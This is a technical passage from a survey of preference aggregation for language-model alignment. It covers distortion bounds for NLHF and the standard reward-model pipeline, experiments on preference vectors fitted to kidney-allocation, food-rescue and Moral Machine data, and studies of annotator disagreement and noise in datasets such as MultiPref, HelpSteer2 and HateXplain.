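That factor is a worst case, and Brodkey and colleagues derive a better guarantee for populations that mostly agree. Let $G$ be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best single policy. The average utility of an NLHF policy is below that of the best single policy by at most $G$ times the difference between the unavoidable factor and one. For example, the factor is 2.53 when $\beta = 5$. If personal favourites would give an average utility of 0.85 and the best single policy gives 0.80, the NLHF policy gives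 at least 0.72, so its distortion is at most 1.11. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from real people's ratings of four coffees, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst.

### The standard pipeline without a limit on drift

Without a limit on drift, the standard pipeline ends up returning the response with the highest fitted score, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved this to twice the factor, which is the tighter bound when $\beta$ is above about 3.8. The table uses whichever bound is lower:

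| $\beta$ | Unavoidable distortion, attained by NLHF | Standard pipeline, at least | Standard pipeline, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

The newer proof compares each response with an imaginary one that everybody values at 0. Let $W$ be the Borda winner's average utility, $B$ the best response's and $Y$ the average over the remaining responses. If the winner beats the best response by majority, the unavoidable factor already limits the loss. Otherwise, two facts about the winner's record against the remaining responses are enough:

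- It wins at least as often as the best response does, which implies $\tfrac{\beta}{4} W \ge s_\beta (B - Y)$.
- It wins at least half the time, which implies $\tfrac{\beta}{4} W \ge s_\beta Y$.

Adding the two inequalities removes $Y$ and leaves $B \le \frac{\beta}{2 s_\beta} W$, which is twice the unavoidable factor.

The lower bound comes from a population in which utility is lost in two stages. At $\beta = 5$, responses A, B and C have average utilities of 0.034, 0.025 and just under 0.010. A only ties with B despite its higher average utility, and C narrowly beats B despite its lower one. If almost every comparison involves B, C has the highest Borda score, although A's average utility is 3.5 times as high. In a direct comparison, 51 per cent of people would choose A over C, but the developer rarely collects that comparison. NLHF never returns C here, because C loses to A.

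According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who collect several answers per pair often keep only the majority's choice. The fit then follows Copeland scores instead of Borda scores. Alipour and Goyal show that this doesn't improve the guarantee, since Copeland's rule has the same upper bound on distortion as Borda, and its distortion is nearly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

Part of the gap between these rules and NLHF arises because these rules always return a single response. Alipour and Goyal prove that any such rule using only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about $5\beta/8$ for large $\beta$. When majorities form a symmetric cycle, the rule has to pick one response even though the rounded win rates don't distinguish the poor response from the others.

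Randomness alone does not guarantee high average utility. Suppose that 100 equally large groups each have their own favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and that everybody values a shared compromise at 0.99. If people answer with little noise, drawing a person at random and returning that person's first choice gives an average utility of about 0.01. Any rule that uses only first choices ignores the fact that everyone ranks the compromise second.

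### Why a limit on drift can make it much worse

When the developer can choose any response, only the one that the fitted reward ranks highest matters. A limit on how far the policy can drift may rule out that response, and the policy then depends on how the reward ranks the others. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the fitted reward gets this ranking badly wrong.

With $\beta = 5$, their construction can look like this:

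| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

In a direct comparison, 71 per cent of users choose A over B. But the majority likes C so much more than either that it almost never chooses A over C, so A gains little from being the majority's second choice. Because of the small minority, users overall choose B over C more often than they choose A over C. If C is more than about 110 times as common in the data as either A or B, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A.

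Suppose the reference policy returns A and B about half the time each and almost never returns C. Within a moderate limit on drift, the developer can move nearly all the probability to A or to B, but not to C. The fitted reward ranks B above A, so average utility ends up about 6.5 times lower than it could be, compared with the factor of 5.07 that was possible without the limit. As $\beta$ grows, the majority chooses A over C exponentially less often, and an exponentially smaller minority is enough to put B ahead of A. At $\beta = 10$, a minority of 0.02 per cent is enough, and A has 500 times B's average utility.

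This happens only if C's starting probability is extremely low. The published proof sets it below $e^{-2e^{\beta}}$, which is about $10^{-129}$ at $\beta = 5$. If C started at one in a billion, with a KL limit of 1, the fitted policy would use much of that limit to make C more likely and would shift less probability from A to B. Its average utility would be 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the best allowed policy, a ratio of only 1.5.

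A particular long response can easily have a probability of $10^{-129}$, but C must also dominate the training comparisons, which is impossible if the compared responses come from the reference model itself. A similar case is more plausible when a developer borrows preference data, or a finished reward model, based on other models' responses. Neither Gölz and colleagues nor Alipour and Goyal could determine how bad the distortion is when the comparisons do come from the reference model, though Alipour and Goyal expect it to be lower.

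NLHF keeps its guarantee under the limit because its policy only has to match or beat other allowed policies. In the example, those policies differ mainly in how they divide the probability between A and B, and most users choose A. The developer has to know that most users choose A, but only about one comparison in 6,000 is between A and B, because C is 110 times as common as either. The method therefore needs a great deal of data, or a preference model that generalizes well from other pairs.

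The standard pipeline can do even worse if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses for three equally large groups, who all value the first response at 1/3. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that liked the previous one best, and its value to each of the other two groups rises by a little less than half of what that group lost. Average utility therefore falls at every step, but a small majority still prefers each response to the one before, because two modest gains affect the logistic choices more than one large loss. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the last response gets the highest fitted score despite having the lowest average utility.

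For any $\beta$, a long enough chain makes the distortion arbitrarily large, but average utility falls slowly along the chain. At $\beta = 5$, the eleventh response still has half the first one's average utility, and a tenfold loss takes a chain of roughly 200 responses. Gölz and colleagues think the result might apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' comparisons, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

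### Linear rewards

Every bad case above is also a bad case for a linear reward with enough features, so the lower bounds apply to linear rewards too. If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then any set of scores is a weighted sum of these features, and so are any person's utilities.

The upper bounds don't apply to linear fits in general, because they assume that the fit ranks responses by Borda score, and a linear fit with fewer features than responses often can't. In the previous section's example, the items were A (2, 1), B (1, 1) and C (0, 0), the annotators had weights (1, 3) or (−1, 0), and the best fit had weights of about (0.27, 0). Suppose there are also two items that almost never appear in training, D (3, −3) and E (−3, 3). Every annotator likes D least and E most, but the fitted reward scores D highest and E lowest. If each person's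 utility scale starts at zero for their least favourite item, the item with the highest reward has an average utility of zero, and the distortion is infinite. This example needs nearly noiseless answers, such as $\beta = 60$. With very noisy answers, a linear fit points along the mean of people's preference vectors, and the loss disappears.

A method designed for linear preferences can use the features to limit distortion. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study noiseless rankings by people whose utilities are linear, with non-negative features and weights that each add up to 1. The best randomized rule has a distortion of order $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, however many items there are. For rules that don't randomize, the best possible distortion is between orders $d^2$ and $d^3$. These bounds don't get worse when someone adds duplicate responses,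 but they are weak for real reward models, since even $\sqrt{d}$ is about 45 with 2,048 features.

### What the model leaves out

Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and assume that the policy can be optimal on each one. They don't address how to estimate preferences on one prompt from answers to similar prompts. According to Halpern and colleagues, a real reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't among the annotators. None of the bounds limits the loss from using one set of weights for every prompt.

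They also assume that $\beta$ is the same for everybody, so a person who answers more consistently again counts as caring more.

Alipour and Goyal raise a problem with using distortion as the measure. Distortion is a ratio of utilities, but people in the model compare responses by the difference in utility. If everyone values A at 0.01 and B at 0.10, B has ten times the utility of A, but at $\beta = 5$ people still choose A in 39 per cent of comparisons. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to both utilities would not change how often people choose each response, but it would reduce the ratio from 10 to less than 1.2.

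Average utility is the only goal in this framework, so a policy can have a distortion of 1 and still give some users no utility. If 90 per cent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10 per cent have the opposite utilities, the policy with the highest average utility always returns A. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to each of several overlapping groups, but their method gives different groups different policies.

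## Tests on preference vectors fitted to real people

The distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't indicate how a single reward would treat an ordinary population. Baharav and colleagues investigated this by fitting preference vectors to recorded choices and applying several rules to the vectors. The rules gave almost the same results until the researchers altered the data to increase disagreement.

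### Where the vectors come from

They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model with linear utilities to each annotator's choices and scaled each resulting vector to length one. Before fitting, they rescaled the feature differences so that every feature varied by the same amount, which keeps the angles between vectors from depending on the features' units.

The kidney data come from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the years already spent waiting and the number of past violent crimes. The 404 people in the dataset each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons, so each vector is based on roughly 180 or more answers.

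The food data come from *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study done with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff judged which organizations should receive a donation. The dataset has 19 people and seven features, such as delivery distance and the local poverty rate. Lee and colleagues built a system in which a separate model of each participant ranks the organizations, and a Borda count combines the rankings without averaging the participants' weights.

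Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should harm in an unavoidable accident. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted a preference vector to each of 1.3 million visitors, who had answered only 14 comparisons each on average, and then averaged the vectors. Baharav and colleagues describe each outcome by 24 features, and 14 answers are far too few to fit a vector of that length. They fitted one vector to the pooled answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses, so the 137 "voters" in this dataset are countries, not people.

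### Angles and disagreement rates

The wedge formula converts the angles between preference vectors into disagreement rates. The average error of the best single reward is then between half the disagreement rate and the full rate.

| | Moral Machine | Kidney allocation | Food rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 137 countries | 404 people | 19 people |
| Average angle between two vectors | 20.7° | 57.1° | 61.7° |
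| Largest angle | 53.5° | 147.3° | 109.6° |
| Average disagreement rate | 12% | 32% | 34% |
| Best single reward's average error | 6–12% | 16–32% | 17–34% |

The angles also allow a closer estimate of the arithmetic mean's average error. The average cosine between the mean and people's vectors is the square root of the average cosine between two random vectors from the group. This puts the error at roughly 9 per cent for Moral Machine, 25 per cent for the kidney data and 26 per cent for the food data, or slightly less.

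The Moral Machine figure gives little information about disagreement between individuals, because each country's vector is a pooled fit that averages away the disagreement among visitors from that country. If individuals' vectors typically lay 45 degrees from their country's vector, in random directions, then the vectors of two random people from countries 21 degrees apart would be about 62 degrees apart.

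In the kidney data, errors in the fitted vectors make people look slightly further apart than they are. If a person's answers match their own preference vector on 84 per cent of random pairs, then with 180 answers and eight features, the fitted vector is typically about 11 degrees from the true one. Two such people with identical preferences would appear about 15 degrees apart, while two who were actually 56 degrees apart would appear 57 degrees apart. Even if everyone's answers matched their vectors on only 67 per cent of pairs, the true average angle between people would still be about 50 degrees.

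### Five rules with nearly the same results

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules. Three are fixed linear rules that use the arithmetic mean, the angular mean or the geometric median of people's vectors. The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared straight-line distances to those vectors, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. The other two, a Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda, combine people's predicted rankings anew for each batch. A pooled fit to noiseless answers would point along the arithmetic mean for items like those in the experiment, although none of the five rules is itself a pooled fit.

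Every voter had an equal share of the population. For each test, the researchers drew 2,000 batches of ten simulated items, with features spread evenly over a sphere. They report the proportionality level of the worst-off voter, which is that voter's agreement with the rule divided by their share of the population. Dividing this level by the number of voters gives the agreement.

On the original kidney data, the levels ran from 132 to 135, depending on the rule. They are this high because one person's share of 404 is only a quarter of one per cent. The worst-off person agrees with about 33 per cent of the orderings under every rule, compared with 81 per cent for the worst-off country in the Moral Machine data and 58 per cent for the worst-off person in the food data.

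Agreement of 33 per cent is worse than a coin toss, and means the person's vector is about 120 degrees from the reward's. If features were normally distributed and a system returned whichever of ten responses the reward scored highest, this person could expect a response 0.77 standard deviations worse than a random one. The published levels describe only the worst-off person, so they don't show how many others are also below 50 per cent.

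The three linear rules give similar results because their weights are almost the same. The arithmetic and angular means are 0.03 degrees apart for Moral Machine, 1.1 for the food data and 1.2 for the kidney data. The geometric median is at most 5.7 degrees from either, so switching between these rules changes anyone's agreement by at most about 3 percentage points.

Baharav and colleagues attribute this to their bound on the gap between the two means, which applies when everyone's vector is within an angle $R$ of a common direction. That bound is too loose to explain the kidney result. Two people in that dataset are 147 degrees apart, so $R$ is at least 74 degrees, and the bound allows a gap of 82 degrees. A more likely reason is that few people are far from the mean. Someone 120 degrees away pulls 2.4 times as hard on the angular mean as on the arithmetic mean, but someone 45 degrees away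 pulls only 1.1 times as hard. When people lie on all sides of the mean, these small extra pulls largely cancel.

The result is consistent with Feffer and colleagues' earlier finding on how the arithmetic mean divides contested pairs. They calculated the minority's share for two uniform groups instead of measuring it on real people's answers. When the groups' preference vectors are 60 degrees apart, close to the average in the kidney and food data, a 10 per cent minority prevails on 8.7 per cent of contested pairs under their formula, and a 30 per cent minority prevails on 28 per cent. At 150 degrees, these shares fall to 2.3 and 12.5 per cent.

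### Keeping only two features

To create more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues reduced each dataset to the two features that made the angles between voters vary most. For the kidney data, these were alcohol consumption and criminal record. For the food data, they were the time since an organization's last donation and its total donations so far. For the Moral Machine data, they were the numbers of large women and male executives in each group.

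The average angle rose to between 78 and 86 degrees, which is close to the 90 degrees expected of random directions. The rules now separated, as the worst-off voter's agreement shows:

| Two-feature data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidney allocation | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
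| Food rescue | 10% | 15% | 4% | 9% | 30% |

The angular mean gives every voter at least their share in all three datasets, while the arithmetic mean fails to do so in the Moral Machine and kidney data. In the kidney data, the angular mean's level is 11 times the arithmetic mean's, but the worst-off person's agreement rises by less than one percentage point. The two means are 2.9 degrees apart there, so nobody's agreement can differ between them by more than 1.6 percentage points.

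With only two features, any fixed linear reward agrees very little with the worst-off person in a large and varied population. If 404 people's vectors were spaced evenly around a circle, every reward would have someone within half a degree of its exact opposite, and that person would agree with at most 0.25 per cent of the orderings. Proportional Sequential Borda, which can return rankings that no set of weights produces, avoids this limit and raises the worst-off person's agreement to 19 per cent.

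The two-feature versions may also exaggerate how much people disagree. Someone who chose patients almost entirely by life years gained still has a full-length vector over alcohol and crime, even though its direction may be mostly noise.

The rules differ much less on two smaller kidney datasets, of 17 and 43 people, from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). In the two-feature versions, the worst-off person agrees with 20 to 22 per cent of orderings in one dataset and 7 to 10 per cent in the other, depending on the rule. Every rule gives everybody at least their share.

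How the two means compare also depends on the voters' shares. Baharav and colleagues repeated the tests with one random set of unequal shares per dataset and concluded that the relative order of the rules was unchanged, but their figures don't fully support this. On the two-feature Moral Machine data, the arithmetic mean now reached a long-run level of 2.4, ahead of the angular mean's 1.5.

### Selecting people who disagree

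For a harder test, they drew random subsets of voters from the two-feature data and kept only those in which the angles between voters had a standard deviation of at least 65 degrees. When directions are spread evenly round a circle, the angles between them have a standard deviation of only 52 degrees, so subsets with distinct camps are more likely to pass the filter. Two exactly opposed camps would pass if the smaller one made up at least about 8 per cent of the subset.

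In these subsets, the levels of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda grew roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the worst-off voter's agreement stayed fairly steady as the subset grew. The levels of the other three rules stayed near 1 and often fell below it, so the worst-off voter's agreement shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

This is the clearest evidence that the angular mean's theoretical protection matters for vectors fitted to real choices, but the situation is unusual. With all the original features, the researchers found no subset that passed the filter.

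### Single batches and the long run

The levels so far are long-run averages. Per-batch levels count the worst-off voter in each batch. On the original data, with batches of ten, they were already 83 to 91 per cent of the long-run levels. In the kidney data, the angular mean's level fell from 135 in the long run to 112 per batch, so the worst-off person in a typical batch agreed with about 28 per cent of the orderings.

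The general theorem about this gap gives no guarantee at that batch size. With 404 equal voters and ten items, it allows the per-batch level to be 313 below the long-run level, but the actual difference was 23.

The gap was larger in some of the two-feature tests. For batches of ten, the angular mean's level fell from 3.3 to 2.1 in the kidney data and from 1.9 to 1.0 in the Moral Machine data. The levels of most rules converged quickly as batches grew. The two Borda rules, which adjust their rankings to each batch, converged most slowly.

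### Features, linear fits and simulated items

These datasets have at most 24 features, all chosen by researchers. A reward model's embedding may have thousands of features that nobody chose, and people's vectors in that space could be much closer together or further apart. The small average angles in these datasets therefore don't show that annotators of language-model responses have similar vectors.

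The linear fit also can't represent some ordinary preferences. The kidney study recorded weight on a scale from 0 for underweight, through 1 for normal weight, to 4 for morbidly obese. No single coefficient on this scale can describe someone who favours patients of normal weight over both underweight and obese ones. The fit finds the closest linear rule and treats the rest of that person's pattern as noise. If two people differ mainly in such patterns, their fitted vectors can be similar.

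The fitting method may also make people's vectors more similar. It uses a standard penalty on large weights, which shrinks them most in directions where the items hardly vary. When features are correlated, these directions are much the same for everyone, so the penalty can remove real differences between people. This should barely affect the kidney vectors, because the study drew most patients' features independently and collected many answers from each person. It could matter more in the food data, whose features include both the income and the poverty rate of the people an organization serves.

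These two features also illustrate a problem with simulated items. Suppose one person favours organizations serving low-income areas and another favours those serving high-poverty areas. They would disagree on half of the simulated pairs but on far fewer real ones, because low-income areas usually have high poverty. Correlations in the opposite direction would increase disagreement, so the experiment's disagreement rates could be too high or too low for a real system's decisions.

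## How much annotators disagree in practice, and how much of it is noise

Several language-model datasets record how different people judged the same responses, so researchers can measure disagreement without fitting preference vectors. Disagreement is common, but it is much harder to tell whether it comes from lasting differences between people or from mistakes, changes of mind and questions that individuals are torn about.

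### Contested pairs in two training datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two reward-model training datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the annotator pool had 227 people, and two of the four annotators for each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Annotators could declare a tie or mark their preference as clear or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5.

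Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes:

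| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

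They concluded that more than 75 per cent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and that most reflected individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

These numbers are weaker evidence for taste than they seem. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. They also didn't code pairs on which annotators agreed for comparison, and two responses often differ in length even when everybody prefers the same one. The ten categories don't include carelessness by annotators, since "errors" means mistakes in the responses. The coding makes taste a plausible explanation for most of the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out hasty judgments by the annotators.

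Their test of reward models doesn't depend on what causes the disagreement. They trained Bradley–Terry models, based on an 8-billion-parameter language model, either on majority votes or on every annotator's answer. They then checked whether a small gap between the two responses' scores identified strongly contested pairs. A contested pair had a smaller gap than one of the other pairs between 44 and 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Training on every answer made the model less confident overall, but no better at identifying contested pairs.

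A different model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, did slightly better. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on strongly contested ones and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. It was a little less decisive when people disagreed, but still far from treating the responses as equal. A model that predicted both an average score and its spread across annotators identified contested pairs 58 to 62 per cent of the time, with about the same accuracy in predicting preferences.

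### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice between two good responses can make annotators disagree even if they would all accept either one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the forced choice. Its 20 Malaysian participants saw prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three responses written by language models. Three people judged each response separately and could accept all of them or none.

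On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A procedure that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the others. On 44 prompts, it would also have to break a tie for first place.

However, chance alone would produce almost the same result. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each person had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had at least two majority-accepted responses, and 46 per cent would have had no unique winner. The study is good evidence that people often find several responses acceptable, but its counts don't show that particular responses appeal to particular groups.

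A reward model can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard either. Training data that contains only forced choices is a greater problem, because an annotator who likes both responses has to pick one, and two such annotators will appear to disagree about half the time.

### Majority labels and the annotator pool

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines hate speech classification using HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6 per cent) they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

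A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80 per cent of unanimous posts but only 58 per cent of disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because three other annotators might have produced a different majority. More worryingly, when the classifier mislabelled a post that was disputed between hateful and offensive, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 71 per cent. Training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label reduced this average to 65 per cent but did not significantly improve accuracy.

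The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58 per cent shared more than half of their highlighted words. They had evidently read the same passage and judged it differently, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. But people may choose almost at random when a post is borderline, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate noise from real differences.

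Who the annotators are can affect the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

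The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points. These effects are modest. Members of the same group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate reward for each demographic group would therefore leave a lot of disagreement within the groups.

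The method of combining ratings mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with the original models, averaging the ratings reduced it by 23, and majority voting by 16. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 4, though this left only about 15 per cent of the responses to train on. Averaging gives one number per response, so one reward is enough to get most of the advantage that training on every rating has over majority voting.

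### Why the published rates differ

These studies define disagreement in different ways:

| Data | People per item | What counts as disagreement | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Opposite choices, at least one of them strong | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Opposite choices, at least one of them strong | 24% |
| HateXplain | 3 | Any difference among three labels | 49% |
| Ali and colleagues | 3.1 on average | Any difference on a five-point scale | 85% |

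The 85 per cent figure would be high even if all raters held the same opinion. Suppose each rater gives the score that matches this opinion 60 per cent of the time, and each of the two neighbouring scores 20 per cent of the time. Three raters would still differ on 77 per cent of items.

Adding annotators also raises the share of disputed items. If 90 per cent of the population prefer A to B, three annotators fail to agree unanimously 27 per cent of the time, and 25 annotators 93 per cent of the time. Two random annotators disagree 18 per cent of the time, however many people the researchers recruit. The bounds on a single reward depend on this pairwise rate, so the percentages in the table can't be substituted into them.

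### More countries and more varied responses

In PRISM, a 2024 dataset, an unusually broad group of 1,500 people from 75 countries gave their preferences about conversations with language models. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that PRISM also records each person's age, education, religion and country, among other details. The conversations are in English.

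A survey of a broad population can miss disagreement if the responses people compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, including some that the researchers had selected to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secularism. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, an average of only 15 per cent of the sets across 21 models included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

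Annotators can't reveal a preference for traditional answers if they never see any. The researchers found that standard training methods couldn't learn such preferences from PRISM either, even though its responses came from 21 models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also found that responses can be similar. It sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8, while responses to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

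Ordinary datasets may therefore contain many disagreements about length and formatting but understate how much people disagree about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used deliberately varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. It is better suited to learning what people disagree about, but its disagreement rate wouldn't apply to the responses a model normally produces.

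### How random errors inflate disagreement

Suppose that on each pair an annotator has a probability $e$ of choosing the response they actually like less, and that these errors are independent. Two people who agree will appear to disagree if exactly one of them makes an error, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. Two people who really disagree will appear to disagree unless exactly one makes an error. If the true disagreement rate is $t$, the measured rate is

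$$D = 2e(1-e) + (1-2e)^2\,t.$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, people with identical preferences would appear to disagree on 18 per cent of pairs. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed on 27 per cent, which could correspond to very different amounts of real disagreement:

| Error rate per answer | Real disagreement | Resulting minimum error for any single reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 13.5% |
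| 5% | 22% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 15% | 3% | 1.5% |

At an error rate of 16 per cent, almost no real disagreement would remain. The bound $D/2$ still holds for the recorded answers, but a reward that contradicts an answer given by mistake doesn't go against the annotator's preferences. Treating all measured disagreement as real therefore overstates how often a single reward must go against annotators' preferences.

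The calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they tend to make the same mistake, such as overlooking a false claim in a fluent response, their errors increase agreement and can hide real differences.

### Changes of mind

Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking people the same question again. In a study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons twice in every session. On average, participants contradicted their own more common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a question involved more trade-offs. If InstructGPT's annotators made errors at similar rates, they could really disagree on anywhere from about 20 per cent of pairs to almost none, though error rates from kidney questions may not apply to chatbot responses.

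These figures somewhat understate how random the answers were. Someone who answered a question by tossing a coin all six times it appeared would depart from their own more common answer only 34 per cent of the time on average, because that answer is whichever side came up more often.

Some of the inconsistency may be a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). The study lasted only about two weeks, so it can't rule out larger changes over months.

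People also changed in different ways. Those with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. A group of 153 people, whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than average, kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. The choices alone don't show whether relying on fewer features comes from careful thought, which a developer would want to respect, or from fatigue, which a developer would want to ignore.

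Keswani and colleagues argue that instability isn't just random noise because it was greater on difficult questions. This is weak evidence, since they measured difficulty by how close a person's fitted scores for the two patients were, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts more random answers when scores are close. More informatively, they found that people who took longer tended to be slightly less consistent, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability.

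### Conflict within one person

A person may also have several priorities that favor different options. Flanigan and Si model this by adding up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if both sums are small, and conflicted if both are large and nearly equal.

Suppose an annotator gives detail and caution equal weights of 0.5. In one pair, response A is 0.8 better than B on detail and 0.7 worse on caution, so the weighted evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. In another pair, A is 0.1 better on detail and the same on caution, so the evidence is 0.05 for A and nothing for B. The annotator is torn over the first pair and hardly cares about the second, but the difference is 0.05 in both, so a Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choice probabilities. A forced choice doesn't record whether the annotator was torn or indifferent, and answers given under conflict may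 look like careless errors.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 20 interviews from a kidney-allocation study. Each interview covered three comparisons. Eighteen participants showed such signs at least once, including one who said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Only 8 showed them on at least two of the three comparisons.

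Forced comparisons can also miss an important priority. Suppose a charity has two donations to allocate between a relative of yours and a stranger. You care a great deal about equal shares and slightly about family. Who should get the first donation depends on who gets the second, so if someone asks you about each donation separately, your concern for equal shares gives you no reason to prefer either person, and you choose your relative both times. A learner would conclude that you care only about family and give your relative both donations. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover this kind of priority from separate pairwise comparisons, no matter how many there are.

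Letting people say they can't decide helps with conflict, but not with priorities of that kind. In simulations with five features, a learner that used reports of indecision had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions. The error was 0.16 with forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference to the error. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real annotators might use the option to avoid difficult questions.

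### Designs that can separate the sources

A study could measure how often answers differ when the same person repeats a question in the same session, when they repeat it weeks later, and when another person answers it. The first rate reflects short-term inconsistency, the second also includes changes of mind, and the third adds lasting differences between people. If the same person's two answers differed on 18 per cent of pairs and two people's answers on 27 per cent, the formula would give a real disagreement rate of 14 per cent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, so Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients.

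Their kidney data include such repeats. The published designs of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 instead have several people judge each pair. MultiPref allows ties, but a tie could mean either indifference or conflict. Ties made up 26 per cent of the answers in the version that *ResponseRank* used, and *ResponseRank* left them out of training, much as the worst-performing learner in Flanigan and Si's simulations did.

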